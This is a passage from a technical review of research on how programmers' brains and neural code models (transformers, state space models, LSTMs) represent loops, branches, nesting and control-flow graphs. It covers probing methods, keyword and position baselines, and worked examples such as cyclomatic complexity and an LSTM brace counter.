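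For each participant and brain system, the group trained a linear classifier on about 1,000 voxels and tested it on a held-out part of the scan. Besides the Multiple Demand and Language systems, they examined the Visual system as a baseline for the code's on-screen layout and the Auditory system as a negative control.

| Brain system | Control flow (accuracy) | Run-time steps (correlation) | Number of tokens (correlation) |
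|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple Demand | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Language | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Visual | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Auditory | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Chance | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

Control flow was clearly decodable from activity in the Multiple Demand and Language systems, with no significant difference between them. The code's layout can't fully explain this, because adding voxels from the Multiple Demand system to those from the Visual system raised accuracy from 0.39 to 0.49, and adding voxels from the Language system instead raised it to 0.45. But participants reading a loop also saw the keyword `for` rather than `if`, and this analysis doesn't separate the response to the keyword from the response to the loop itself.

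Activity in the Multiple Demand system predicted run-time steps significantly better than activity in the Language system did. In an article published by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Srikant gave the number of times a loop runs as an example of such a dynamic property. But run-time steps correlate strongly with the presence of a loop, which affects the brain data too, so the result is only weak evidence that these regions track iterations.

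In a second experiment, the group used brain activity to predict each model's vector for the program on the screen. They scored each prediction by whether it was closer to the right program's vector than to those of other programs, with chance at 0.50. Predictions from the Multiple Demand system scored 0.60 for CodeBERTa, 0.59 for CodeTransformer, 0.58 for bag-of-words, 0.57 for the other five models, including seq2seq, and 0.56 for a sum of random token vectors. Only the top three scored significantly higher than the random vectors, and one of them, bag-of-words, contains only token counts. For predictions from the Language system, only CodeBERTa scored significantly higher than the random vectors.

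Srikant and colleagues concluded that the brain signals they could measure "primarily encode token-level information". They suggested that the programs were simple enough for tokens alone to reveal the properties.

They nevertheless argued that the Multiple Demand system may encode more than tokens. When they ranked the four properties by how well each could be decoded, the order for this system was the same as for CodeBERT, CodeBERTa and CodeTransformer. This is thin evidence, because two random rankings of four items agree one time in 24, and TF-IDF, which only counts and weights tokens, also matched the brain ranking exactly.

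### Loops, branches and recursion in other brain studies

Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020) found that activity in a network of frontal and parietal regions distinguished `for` loops from `if` conditionals (*Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*). *Contribution of the language network to the comprehension of Python programming code*, a later analysis of their data, addresses the keyword problem more directly.

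The 15 participants read five-line functions that all had the same indentation pattern. Half of the functions had a loop and half had a conditional. The loops either began with `for` or were list comprehensions, which are Python expressions with `for` in the middle. The conditionals either used `if` or multiplied an action by a condition, so that a false condition gave zero and no keyword was needed.

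Participants also memorised scrambled functions, which contained the same words and symbols in a random order within each line. If the words alone were enough for decoding, a classifier should distinguish loops from conditionals in the scrambled functions too. According to the study, the presence of different words did not explain the decoding in language regions. This is better evidence for structure than the 2022 result, although scrambling changed the task as well as the word order, because participants had to remember functions with no computation to follow.

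In a more recent study, *Stronger Alignment between Brain Activity and LLM Embeddings during Code Writing*, Karas, Chang and colleagues (2026) analysed brain scans of 23 students taken while they typed short C++ answers and English prose. They gave the text typed so far to six open code models from the CodeGemma, DeepSeek and StarCoder2 families, and used the resulting vectors to predict activity in each voxel. Average scores over the 10,000 best-predicted voxels ranged from 0.540 to 0.584 for code and from 0.463 to 0.491 for prose. A separate comparison across participants narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

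Karas and colleagues tested eight layers in each model and found no significant difference between the layers. They interpret this as evidence that information processing is distributed across the layers. A simpler possibility is that every layer retains something basic, such as the identity of recent tokens, and that this predicts brain activity. The study didn't label loops or branches, so its results don't show where a model represents them.

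Recursion has received much less attention. In a master's thesis, *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data on Program Comprehension*, Lampel (2023) trained classifiers to tell whether a programmer was reading recursive or iterative code. They were 68 percent accurate for experienced programmers, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Lampel warns that the available datasets are small. Keywords may also have affected the result, because iterative code normally contains a loop keyword and recursive code doesn't need one. Outside programming, *Recursive music elucidates neural mechanisms* compared recursive and iterative rules for building melodies and found different brain activity when people imagined the next level of a melody. None of these studies compares recursion in the brain with recursion in a code model.

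### Separating the keyword from the loop

A model's signal for `for` may reflect the English word rather than the code keyword, so this is the most basic thing to check. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) describes a search through about 2.5 million features learned from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a general language model. The search found 310 apparent matches for control-flow keywords, half of them for `for`, but all of them were matches for ordinary English words. The `for` features, for example, also matched translations of the preposition, such as German "für".

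One remedy is to put the keyword where it has no effect on control flow. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) compared real constructs with "checker prompts", which contain the same keyword inside a string, comment or variable name. Across 24 Python constructs, linear probes on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B distinguished the two with 97.6 to 99.7 percent accuracy at all 28 layers.

The bag-of-words explanation is weaker here because the keyword occurs in both classes. Still, a quotation mark or comment sign before the word may be enough to tell the classes apart, which would also explain why the probes did so well from the earliest layers. The result shows that the model's activations distinguish a working `for` from a mention of the word, but not that they represent the loop's body or its repetition.

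#### Held-out keywords

A stricter test excludes a word from the probe's training data. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) does this for verbs in natural language. In "Anna promised Ben to leave", Anna is the one who will leave, while in "Anna persuaded Ben to leave", it is Ben. A probe could get every such sentence right by memorising the answer for each verb. To prevent this, the method excludes every sentence containing a given verb from training, then tests the probe on that verb. The training data must still include both kinds of answer, since a probe trained on only one would always give that answer.

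For code, we could train a probe to distinguish `for` loops from `if` branches and test it on `while` loops. Including branches is important because they also have a colon and an indented body. Success would suggest that the hidden states contain some information about loops that doesn't depend on the word `for`. This test was not possible with the 2022 programs because `for` was their only loop keyword.

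#### Matched pairs

Matched pairs go further by keeping the words constant. These two fragments compute the same total from exactly the same tokens:

```
# the loop contains the branch
for n in numbers:
    if flag:
        total = total + n

# the branch contains the loop
if flag:
    for n in numbers:
        total = total + n
```

Without the comments, which are only for the reader, the two fragments have the same bag-of-words vector and the same sum of random token vectors. A probe on either representation can therefore do no better than chance at deciding which construct is the outer one. A probe on a code model that does better must be using information about token order.

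Even this isn't conclusive evidence of nesting, level (b), because the probe might only detect which keyword comes first. Placing a separate loop or branch before some of the fragments would remove that shortcut.

#### Baselines for everything else

A probe for "inside a loop" could also do fairly well from a token's position alone, because loop bodies rarely start at the first token of a program. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run, and states from early positions succeed more often. One control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than this control, so their performance did not depend on position alone.

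Baselines that use only the text are equally useful. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) compares simple text classifiers with probes that predict how demanding a question is. The probes reached about 90 percent, and the text classifiers did substantially worse. On the 2022 programs, however, bag-of-words matched or beat every neural model at identifying control flow.

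Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, used a particularly full set of baselines. They studied Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent that calls external functions. The probe had to predict whether the output of one call supplied an argument to another, as when a customer lookup returns the customer number used to find an order. This relation is closer to data dependence than to a loop, but the same baselines would work for control flow.

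They measured AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true link above a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5.

| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden states, with random labels (average) | 0.491 |
| Untrained network's hidden states, plus position | 0.738 |
| Position only | 0.792 |
| Names and distance of the calls, plus position | 0.823 |
| Overlapping text, names and position | 0.830 |
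| Trained model's hidden states, linear probe | 0.869 |
| Trained model's hidden states, non-linear probe | 0.866 |

The linear probe's advantage is 0.378 over random labels but only 0.039 over the best text baseline, though the smaller margin is still statistically significant. That margin is the better estimate of what the hidden states add to the visible text. The linear and non-linear probes performed almost equally well, so the dispute about probe types matters little here.

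Sun and Kazakov also changed the inputs. Swapping one identifier for another valid one barely changed the links the probe decoded, but replacing a function's response with an empty result changed them considerably. This suggests that the probe tracks the structure of the calls more than the particular values, although only 32 of the 120 swaps affected a value that a later call would need.

Finally, they used activation patching to copy hidden states from one run into another. The patch changed what the probe decoded later in the run, but the agent still made the same function call.

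## Counts, nesting and control-flow graphs in transformer code models

A single keyword shows that a program contains a `for` loop, but finding where the loop's body ends (level b) or which statement can run next (level c) requires knowing how the tokens are arranged. Since 2021, researchers have probed transformer code models for this kind of structure with tasks that range from counting constructs to recovering whole graphs. Scores generally fall as the tasks get harder, but some tasks that look structural require only counting.

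### Counting constructs in Java methods

Karmakar and Robbes defined 15 probing tasks on Java methods for INSPECT. For each task they selected 10,000 methods, with every label equally common, and left out methods that only get or set a value. They used 60 percent of the methods to train a linear probe, 20 percent to tune it and 20 percent to test it. The probe received one vector per method, usually the hidden state of a special summary token. They probed every layer of eight code models with 84 to 223 million weights and compared them with BERT, a transformer trained on English books and Wikipedia.

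One of the easier tasks was sorting keywords, operators and symbols into ten classes, including flow control (`for`, `if`, `return` and so on). The test words did not appear in the training data, as in the held-out keyword tests described in the previous section. The best code model, CodeReviewer, scored 79.2 percent, compared with 54.0 for BERT and 10 for guessing. Training on code therefore seems to group keywords by function, and this grouping seems to extend to new words. Scores peaked at the first layer, where a token's hidden state reflects little of its context. The flow control class includes both `return` and `for`, so the result is not specific to loops.

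Four other tasks concern control flow more directly:

- Code-structure count is the number of `if`, `for`, `while`, `do-while`, `switch` and `try` blocks in the method.
- Maximum indentation is the depth of the most deeply nested line.
- Cyclomatic complexity is the number of linearly independent paths through the control-flow graph.
- Npath complexity is the number of possible execution paths, not counting repeated trips around a loop.

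The table gives each model's accuracy in percent at its best layer. The last column is for sorting methods into five classes by length, a task with no special connection to control flow.

| Model | Structure count | Maximum indentation | Cyclomatic | Npath | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| BERT (English) | 31.8 | 59.5 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 81.3 |
| CodeBERT | 39.0 | 64.7 | 39.5 | 32.3 | 82.8 |
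| GraphCodeBERT | 39.5 | 63.4 | 36.8 | 35.4 | 80.0 |
| CodeT5 | 32.5 | 57.4 | 31.1 | 31.5 | 86.3 |
| UniXcoder | 30.6 | 51.4 | 28.1 | 29.3 | 81.8 |
| CodeReviewer | 29.2 | 51.0 | 28.1 | 29.3 | 88.5 |
| CodeBERTa | 31.5 | 45.6 | 29.0 | 29.3 | 83.4 |
| JavaBERT | 28.9 | 44.3 | 28.1 | 25.0 | 75.2 |
| PLBART | 26.8 | 36.8 | 25.1 | 24.8 | 86.7 |

### Cyclomatic and Npath complexity

The two complexity measures place very different demands on a model, although they sound alike. This Java method, whose statements are numbered, adds up the positive values in an array and caps the result at 100.

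```
   int cappedSum(int[] numbers) {
1      int total = 0;
2      for (int n : numbers) {
3          if (n > 0) {
4              total = total + n;
           }
       }
5      if (total > 100) {
6          total = 100;
       }
7      return total;
   }
```

For a control-flow graph with $N$ nodes, $E$ edges and a single exit, the cyclomatic complexity is

$$V = E - N + 2$$

The graph of `cappedSum` has seven nodes and nine edges (1→2, 2→3, 2→5, 3→4, 3→2, 4→2, 5→6, 5→7 and 6→7), so $V = 9 - 7 + 2 = 4$.

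To compute Npath, we multiply the option counts of consecutive statements and add one for each block that can be skipped. The `if` inside the loop has two options, so the loop has three: skipping it, entering it with a positive number, or entering it with a number that isn't positive. The final `if` has two options, which makes 3 × 2 = 6 paths.

Cyclomatic complexity can be computed by counting decisions, although Karmakar and Robbes describe it as a test of more advanced reasoning because a model would need to represent how the constructs relate to one another. Every node except the exit has one outgoing edge, and every two-way decision adds one more. A graph with $N$ nodes and $D$ decisions therefore has $E = N - 1 + D$ edges, which gives $V = D + 1$. In `cappedSum`, the `for` and the two `if` keywords give 3 + 1 = 4 without any need to build the graph. Npath, however, depends on how the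 decisions are arranged. Three `if` statements in a row give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, while three nested ones give only 4, although the cyclomatic complexity is 4 in both cases.

Maximum indentation also depends on the arrangement, since two blocks in a row can contain the same tokens as two nested blocks. Preprocessing removed tabs and line breaks, so a model had to infer the depth mainly from the braces. Indentation and Npath are therefore better tests of level (b), whereas structure count and cyclomatic complexity are closer to level (a).

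The low scores on the two counting tasks are surprising because a linear probe could recover the number of constructs $n$ exactly if a hidden state encoded it along one direction. The probe would give each possible answer $k$ the score $kn - k^2/2$, which is highest when $k = n$. A plain list of token counts, like the bag-of-words baseline in the 2022 study by Srikant and colleagues, would let a probe do this almost perfectly, but the best code model scored only 39.5 percent. Karmakar and Robbes found that the probes were much better at recognising methods with a count of zero than those with any other count. The summary vectors apparently distinguish "none" from "some" but encode the number only roughly.

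### Where English-trained BERT kept up

BERT came third on both indentation and cyclomatic complexity, ahead of six of the eight code models. The best code model beat it by 7.7 points on structure count, 5.2 on indentation, 4.9 on cyclomatic complexity and 6.4 on Npath, compared with 25.2 on keyword classes. Each test set had 2,000 methods, so gaps of a point or so could be due to chance. Only CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT clearly beat BERT on all four tasks.

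BERT was trained on little or no code, so most of what these probes decoded must be available without training on Java, perhaps from the number of braces, the length of the method, or words like `if` and `while`, which are also English. The margin over BERT is the fairest estimate of what code training adds. Karmakar and Robbes attribute the small margins to the code models being weak rather than BERT being strong.

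They also considered whether the probes relied on length. PLBART ranked second on length but last on all four control-flow tasks, so doing well on length isn't enough to do well on control flow. That doesn't rule out some reliance on length in the other models. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a more direct control. Its probe predicts whether Qwen3-4B will solve a programming problem. After prompt length was linearly removed, the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.657 for length alone. The same correction would work for complexity.

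INSPECT's results by layer are only a rough guide. Structure count and both complexity measures peaked in the early-middle layers and indentation in the middle ones, but CodeReviewer and CodeBERTa generally did best at their last layer. The results also don't cover GPT-style models. Karmakar and Robbes tried CodeGPT and CodeGen but left them out because the scores were so low that they suspected a problem with the method.

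### Relations in the syntax tree

A count describes a whole method, so a stricter test of nesting is whether hidden states show which tokens belong together in the syntax tree. *What Do They Capture?* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reported evidence of this in CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. Attention in both models lined up with the syntax tree, distances between hidden states reflected distances in the tree, and a probe could partly rebuild it.

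*AST-Probe* (Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado, 2022) recovered whole syntax trees from the models' hidden states, including node labels such as those for loops. The probe projects the hidden states onto a smaller space, then predicts, for each pair of neighbouring tokens, how high in the tree their branches meet and what kind of node they meet at. Across five models and three programming languages, the middle layers held most of this information, and it fitted into far fewer dimensions than the full hidden state. This is some evidence that the encoding is compact, but not that it is confined to a few neurons.

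Anand and colleagues argued that methodological choices had made such results look better than they were. Wan and colleagues had counted only attention weights above 0.3, which discards more than 99.5 percent of them, and had compared the heads with the best precision, the share of a head's strong links that match a real relation in the tree. A head can achieve high precision by linking each token to the next, since neighbouring tokens on a line are always related. Such a head misses nearly all the longer relations, including those between a loop's header and its body.

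When Anand and colleagues lowered the cutoff to 0.05 and chose heads that balanced precision against the share of relations found, attention covered 30 to 40 percent of syntactic relations and about half of data-flow relations. The deeper layers of models like CodeBERT did worse in this analysis, whereas Wan and colleagues had concluded that the last two layers represent syntax best.

#### Is the encoding linear?

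Many earlier probes assumed a linear encoding. Anand and colleagues instead used DirectProbe, which trains no classifier. It groups the hidden states for each label into clusters that don't overlap with those for other labels, then assigns each new example to the nearest cluster. If one cluster per label is enough, a linear boundary can separate the labels. The researchers usually found about twice as many clusters as labels and concluded that code models encode syntax and data flow non-linearly.

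If so, the linear probes in INSPECT may understate what the models represent. But the evidence is less uniform than the conclusion suggests. Four of the eight models in the main table needed exactly five clusters when predicting the distance in the tree between a keyword and an identifier, a task with five possible distances.

#### Keywords and identifiers

For control flow, the most important part of the critique concerns links between keywords and identifiers, such as between `if` and the variable it tests. Anand and colleagues compared the graph of strong attention links with the syntax tree by counting the edges they would have to add or remove to make the two match. Including keyword–identifier relations raised the count per token by a factor of 1.5 to 2. In one CodeBERT head, `if` attended to the operator `is` in its condition but not to the variable `ignore`.

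The hidden states gave a similar but milder result. At the last layer, accuracy across the models ranged from 0.64 to 0.82 for keyword–identifier pairs two steps apart in the tree, and from 0.41 to 0.60 for pairs six steps apart. Guessing among five distances would give 0.20, so the hidden states contain a good deal of information about these relations, but not enough to identify the distance reliably.

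Anand and colleagues concluded that such models cannot work out which path a program will take, because the path depends on the condition attached to each `if`, `for` or `while`. They suggested that this might be a fundamental limitation of transformers. Their experiments don't support such a strong claim, because they tested syntax trees and data flow, not control-flow graphs or execution. The lack of a direct link between two tokens also doesn't mean that the information is missing, since it can pass through a third token over several layers.

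In a left-to-right model, some of these links can't exist because the condition comes after the `if`. The hidden state at `var1` in `if var1 == var2:` also can't show whether a comparison follows. CodeGen, the largest model in the study, is a left-to-right model, so its low scores may be partly due to where the researchers looked.

#### The same tests without attention

A newer study from the same research group, *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2026), applied DirectProbe to CodeSSM, a state space model, and compared it with RoCoder, a transformer. Instead of attention, CodeSSM uses learned filters that run along the program in both directions to combine information from different tokens. The two models were similar in size and were trained on the same amount of data, so the comparison is unusually well controlled.

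After pretraining, CodeSSM's hidden states were better than RoCoder's at capturing which tokens share a parent in the syntax tree and how far apart tokens are in that tree. The two models captured data flow about equally well in the early layers, but CodeSSM did much better in the deeper ones. RoCoder's scores fell in its final layers, as Anand and colleagues had found in other transformers. CodeSSM did best at layer 8 of 12 on shared parents and data flow, and at layer 10 on tree distance. In both layers, one filter favoured nearby tokens and the other distant ones.

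Further training could undo this advantage. After Wu and colleagues fine-tuned both models to infer variable types, CodeSSM lost information about short-range syntax and RoCoder gained some. CodeSSM's early filters had shifted towards nearby tokens. Adding a separate path for short-range patterns raised its type-inference score from 59.2 to 60.0, and using eight filters in each direction raised it to 61.2.

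The results show that hidden states can carry a program's structure without attention. Wu and colleagues use distance in the syntax tree as a proxy for a model's understanding of program flow, but this proxy is weak for loops because a syntax tree has no edge from the loop body back to the header.

### Which statement can run next

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, tested for those edges directly. The work, which they later extended, covers four smaller models (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder and the encoder of CodeT5) and three larger ones (CodeT5+, CodeLlama-7B and StarCoder). The programs came from Java250 (Java) and POJ-104 (C and C++), but they tested the larger models mainly on Java.

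The program-analysis tool Joern built a control-flow graph, a control-dependence graph and a data-dependence graph for each program. Each node corresponded to a span of code, such as one statement or loop header. A pair of spans received the label 1 if the graph had an edge between them and 0 if it didn't. An attention layer, trained as part of the probe, condensed each span's hidden states into one vector, and a small non-linear classifier predicted the label from the two vectors.

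The labels for `sum_even`, the Python function from the first section, show how the graphs differ. In each pair of lines, the edge would run from the first to the second.

| Lines | Control flow | Control dependence | Data dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (`total = 0`), 3 (`for`) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (`for`), 4 (`if`) | 1 | 1 | 1, through `n` |
| 4 (`if`), 5 (`total = total + n`) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 (`total = total + n`), 3 (`for`) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
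| 3 (`for`), 6 (`return`) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (`total = 0`), 5 (`total = total + n`) | 0 | 0 | 1, through `total` |

The pair (5, 3) is an edge back to the loop header, and only the control-flow graph has it.

Ma and colleagues scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. From the numbers of true and false positives ($TP$, $FP$) and true and false negatives ($TN$, $FN$), it is

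$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Probes for whether two nodes belong to the same small unit of the syntax tree scored above 0.7 in several layers and models. Even CodeBERT, which was trained without explicit data-flow information, scored above 0.6 on both control and data dependence. Across the models, scores were highest for control dependence, followed by data dependence and then control flow. CodeT5 was the best of the smaller models on both kinds of dependence, and GraphCodeBERT was slightly better on control flow.

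#### Why control flow came last

Ma and colleagues explain the order by noting that a control-flow graph approximates the program's execution, which language models were known to handle poorly. Another possible explanation is that the tasks differ in the shortcuts they allow. In every positive pair for control dependence, one span must be a condition or a loop header, which usually contains a keyword such as `if` or `for`. The two spans in a positive pair for data dependence usually share a variable name. Control-flow edges can start at any statement, and the statements they connect need not share a word.

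We can estimate the effect on `sum_even`. Its five lines form 20 ordered pairs of different lines. A rule that ignores the code and links each line to the next finds three of the six control-flow edges and adds one false edge:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{3 \cdot 13 - 1 \cdot 3}{\sqrt{4 \cdot 6 \cdot 14 \cdot 16}} \approx 0.49$$

On control dependence, the same rule scores 0.67. If it also requires the first line to begin with `for` or `if`, it scores a perfect 1. The results would be less clean for larger functions, but in this example the rule reproduces part of the observed order without any representation of execution.

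It also shows the limits of a single score for the whole graph. The next-line rule misses both edges back to the loop header and still scores 0.49. Ma and colleagues don't report these edges separately, so a model could get a moderate score on control flow without representing the loop's repetition at all. A better test would score only the edges that don't lead to the next line and compare the result with that of a classifier that is given only the text.

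Testing a trained probe on a different collection of programs would also expose some shortcuts. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) trains linear probes for program properties at five layers, from 1 to 40, and tests each probe on a benchmark it was not trained on. The study also includes a control with shuffled labels.

Anand and colleagues found weak links between keywords and the identifiers in their conditions, but they compared single tokens without any training. Their results do not necessarily contradict those of Ma and colleagues, who trained a non-linear classifier on all the tokens in a span combined. Information about a loop header could be spread over its tokens, so that a probe on the whole span detects it even though a comparison of two tokens does not.

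#### Shallow layers in larger models

The best layer depended on the task. For pairs in the syntax tree, the smaller models peaked between layers 2 and 4 of 12. The larger ones peaked at layers 4 and 5, even though CodeLlama has 32 layers and StarCoder has 40. For labeling each token's role, such as whether a parenthesis belongs to a condition or a function call, scores generally rose with depth.

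The larger models also did better in their shallow layers on control flow and both kinds of dependence, and StarCoder's scores dropped sharply in its deep layers. The larger models had no clear overall advantage. Ma and colleagues suggest that a wide hidden state holds so many kinds of information that any one of them is harder to detect. StarCoder's hidden states have 6,144 coordinates, compared with 768 in CodeBERT. Ma and colleagues also point out that a decoder is trained to predict the next token and may give less weight to the overall structure. The results for CodeT5+, which has both an encoder and a decoder, fit this second explanation because its scores dropped where the decoder begins.

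The drop was larger when the probe had to decide whether two spans, however far apart, belonged to the same dependence graph. For the smaller models, the probe scored higher on data dependence than on control dependence in this task, the reverse of the result for single edges.

Larger models may still use structure after layer 5, despite the early peak. A deep layer may have already turned the information into a prediction, or may store it in a form that the probe can't learn from the available examples. A high score in a shallow layer also doesn't show that the information is usable. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out the same limit of external probes.

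### Dependency graphs with loop headers

The most recent of these studies, *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026), looks for structure while a model is still writing its answer. It represents the solution to a problem as a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, in which each node is a step, each arrow leads from a step to another that depends on it, and the arrows never form a cycle. Linear probes use the hidden states to predict how deep a node is in the graph, how far apart two nodes are, and whether an arrow connects them. The study then combines these predictions into a reconstructed graph.

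Most of the evidence comes from logic puzzles. In Qwen3-14B, all three probes did best around layer 25 and slightly worse in the last layers. They scored much lower with bag-of-words features, hidden states computed without the puzzle's facts and rules, or shuffled labels. The reconstructed graphs were poor for the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights and much better for those with 4 to 14 billion. In the two older studies of code, by contrast, larger models had no advantage or did worse. The tasks and models are too different for a direct comparison, but the older pattern may not hold for newer models.

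For code, Zhong and colleagues built each graph from a reference Python solution to a problem in TACO, a collection of programming exercises. They used 170 problems for training, 30 for development and 60 for testing. Assignments, conditions, loop headers and return statements are nodes. A statement depends on the lines that last set the variables it reads, and on any `if` or loop header around it. The converter also expands calls to helper functions so that the steps inside them appear in the graph.

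In `sum_even`, the loop header in line 3 would be a control node, with arrows to lines 4 and 5. This tests control dependence, part of level (c), in a current family of open models. But because the graph can't contain a cycle, it has no arrow from line 5 back to line 3. It also can't show that `total` in one iteration depends on `total` in the previous one.

Zhong and colleagues tested several 4-billion-weight variants of Qwen3 as the models wrote programs. The recovered graph generally became more accurate before the share of correct answers rose, and variants with better graphs ended up with more correct answers. This link was noisier than for the logic puzzles, possibly because the target graph came from the reference solution, so a model that writes a different but correct program may get a low graph score. The paper reports the best layer's score at each point during generation, which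 doesn't show where in the network loop headers are represented. It gives the comparison with bag-of-words features for logic and arithmetic but not for code.

In one experiment, the group also slightly changed the hidden states of Qwen3-4B at layer 21, in the direction that made the probes' predictions match the correct graph. On logic puzzles that the model had originally got wrong, correct answers rose from 47 to 63 out of 363 attempts, and to 73 with two further adjustments. Accuracy on puzzles it had originally solved hardly changed. This suggests that the model uses the states that the probes read, at least for logic. The reported comparison is only with the unchanged model, and a comparison with random changes of the same size would make the evidence stronger. The group did not try the intervention on code.

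The code experiment excludes recursion by design. The converter rejects any solution in which a function calls itself, as `factorial` does, and stops expanding helper functions that would lead back to an earlier call.

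## Single cells and whole vectors in recurrent code models

The probes in the previous section read whole hidden states, so they could not show whether a few neurons carried the information or all of them did. An early attempt to read single neurons, in 2015, found cells in a recurrent network trained on code that appeared to track brackets, indentation and `if` conditions. Later work on code2vec instead found information spread over hundreds of dimensions. In 2023, Srikant and colleagues proposed isolating the weights that encode loops. Two of the three models in their proposal, seq2seq and code2seq (a relative of code2vec), were recurrent like the 2015 network.

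### How an LSTM cell can keep a count

At each step, an LSTM uses the current input and the previous hidden state to compute four vectors. Three are gates with values between 0 and 1: the input gate $i$, the forget gate $f$ and the output gate $o$. The fourth, $g$, has values between −1 and 1 and proposes a change to the memory. The cell's memory $c_t$ and its visible output $h_t$ are then

$$c_t = f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g, \qquad h_t = o \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

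The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, so each cell has its own memory and gates. A cell can hold a number for as long as its forget gate stays near 1 and its input gate stays near 0.

Such a cell can count how deeply a piece of code is nested. Suppose that $f$ is always 1, and that $i$ is 1 at a brace and 0 at every other character. Let $g$ be +0.5 at an opening brace and −0.5 at a closing one. On `cappedSum`, the Java method from the previous section, the cell would go through these values:

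| Brace | Depth | $c_t$ | $\tanh(c_t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| method opens | 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| `for` opens | 2 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| first `if` opens | 3 | 1.5 | 0.91 |
| first `if` closes | 2 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| `for` closes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| second `if` opens | 2 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| second `if` closes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| method closes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The memory increases in equal steps, but the output increases in shrinking steps, so deep levels would be harder for the rest of the network to tell apart than shallow ones. The count also decays if the forget gate is slightly below 1. At 0.99, 37 percent of a value remains after 100 characters.

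A counter like this depends on other cells. A brace inside a comment should not change the depth, so the input gate must stay closed there, and that requires another cell to signal that the text is a comment. Damage to that cell would make the count wrong even though the depth is stored elsewhere.

The cell counts braces in the text, not loop iterations. The network reads the body of the `for` loop once, however many times the program would run it. The count therefore gives information about nesting, which is level (b), but doesn't distinguish a loop from a branch or any other block.

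### Cells in a network trained on the Linux source

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, looked for cells that behave this way. They trained recurrent networks of one to three layers to predict the next character in two texts, Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and about 6.2 million characters of C code from the Linux kernel. To inspect a cell, they coloured each character by the cell's value there, from red for −1 to blue for +1, and looked for patterns.

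Some cells tracked recognizable features of the text. One started high at the beginning of each line and decayed until the next line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments or strings, or in the parentheses after `if`. Another grew stronger as the code's indentation increased. None of the cells the paper describes responded specifically to loops.

The `if` cell is active during the condition of an `if` statement, not during the branch. In the C statement `if (n > 0) total += n;` it would be on during `(n > 0)` and off during `total += n`. The cell must do more than recognise a keyword, since it has to switch off at the parenthesis that closes the condition, but it doesn't mark which statements the condition controls. The indentation cell may just count the tabs at the start of each line. Kernel code is indented with tabs, so a cell that did this would look the same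 as one that tracked blocks. Running the network on code without indentation would distinguish the two.

Karpathy and colleagues also examined the gates and found several cells whose forget gates were almost always "right-saturated", meaning above 0.9. They described these cells as nearly perfect integrators, which add up their inputs and lose almost nothing. A value above 0.9 doesn't establish this by itself, because a gate at exactly 0.9 loses about two thirds of a stored value within ten characters. Another cell provides better evidence of long memory. It stayed on throughout a quotation of about 230 characters, although training had passed error signals back over only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells learn on short quotations and generalise to longer ones.

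#### How many cells, and whether the network used them

In his 2015 blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy estimates that about 5 percent of cells had learned something interpretable, which would be about 26 cells in a layer of 512. The post gives no criterion for "interpretable", and Karpathy writes that he picked his examples because they looked interesting. Neither the post nor the paper measures how often a cell was right, for instance how many `if` conditions it missed.

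The research group didn't ablate any of these cells, so the evidence doesn't show that the network used them. The LSTM did use some long-range information, however. The group compared the probability it gave to closing braces with the probability given by a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from the 20 before it. When the matching opening brace was within 20 characters, the LSTM was only slightly better. Its advantage increased until the distance reached about 60 characters, then slowly shrank. The 20-gram model had no access to opening braces more than 20 characters back, so the LSTM must have retained some information about them, in the depth-like cell or elsewhere.

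Later papers sometimes described the cells in stronger terms. Lanchantin and Gao (2018) wrote in *Exploring the Naturalness of Buggy Code with Recurrent Neural Networks* that the cells "were responsible for code semantics such as indentation, if statements, and comments". They cited the finding as a reason to use an LSTM to find buggy lines in Java. The LSTM did slightly better than an n-gram model, but they did not test any cells themselves. "Responsible" implies that the network would handle indentation or `if` statements worse without those cells, which nobody had checked.

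### Nested parentheses in LSTMVis

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) replaced inspection by eye with a search tool. The user selects a stretch of text and a threshold, and the tool lists the cells whose activation stays above the threshold throughout. It then searches the rest of the data for stretches where the same cells exceed the threshold. If the matches share a property, such as nesting depth, the cells may encode it.

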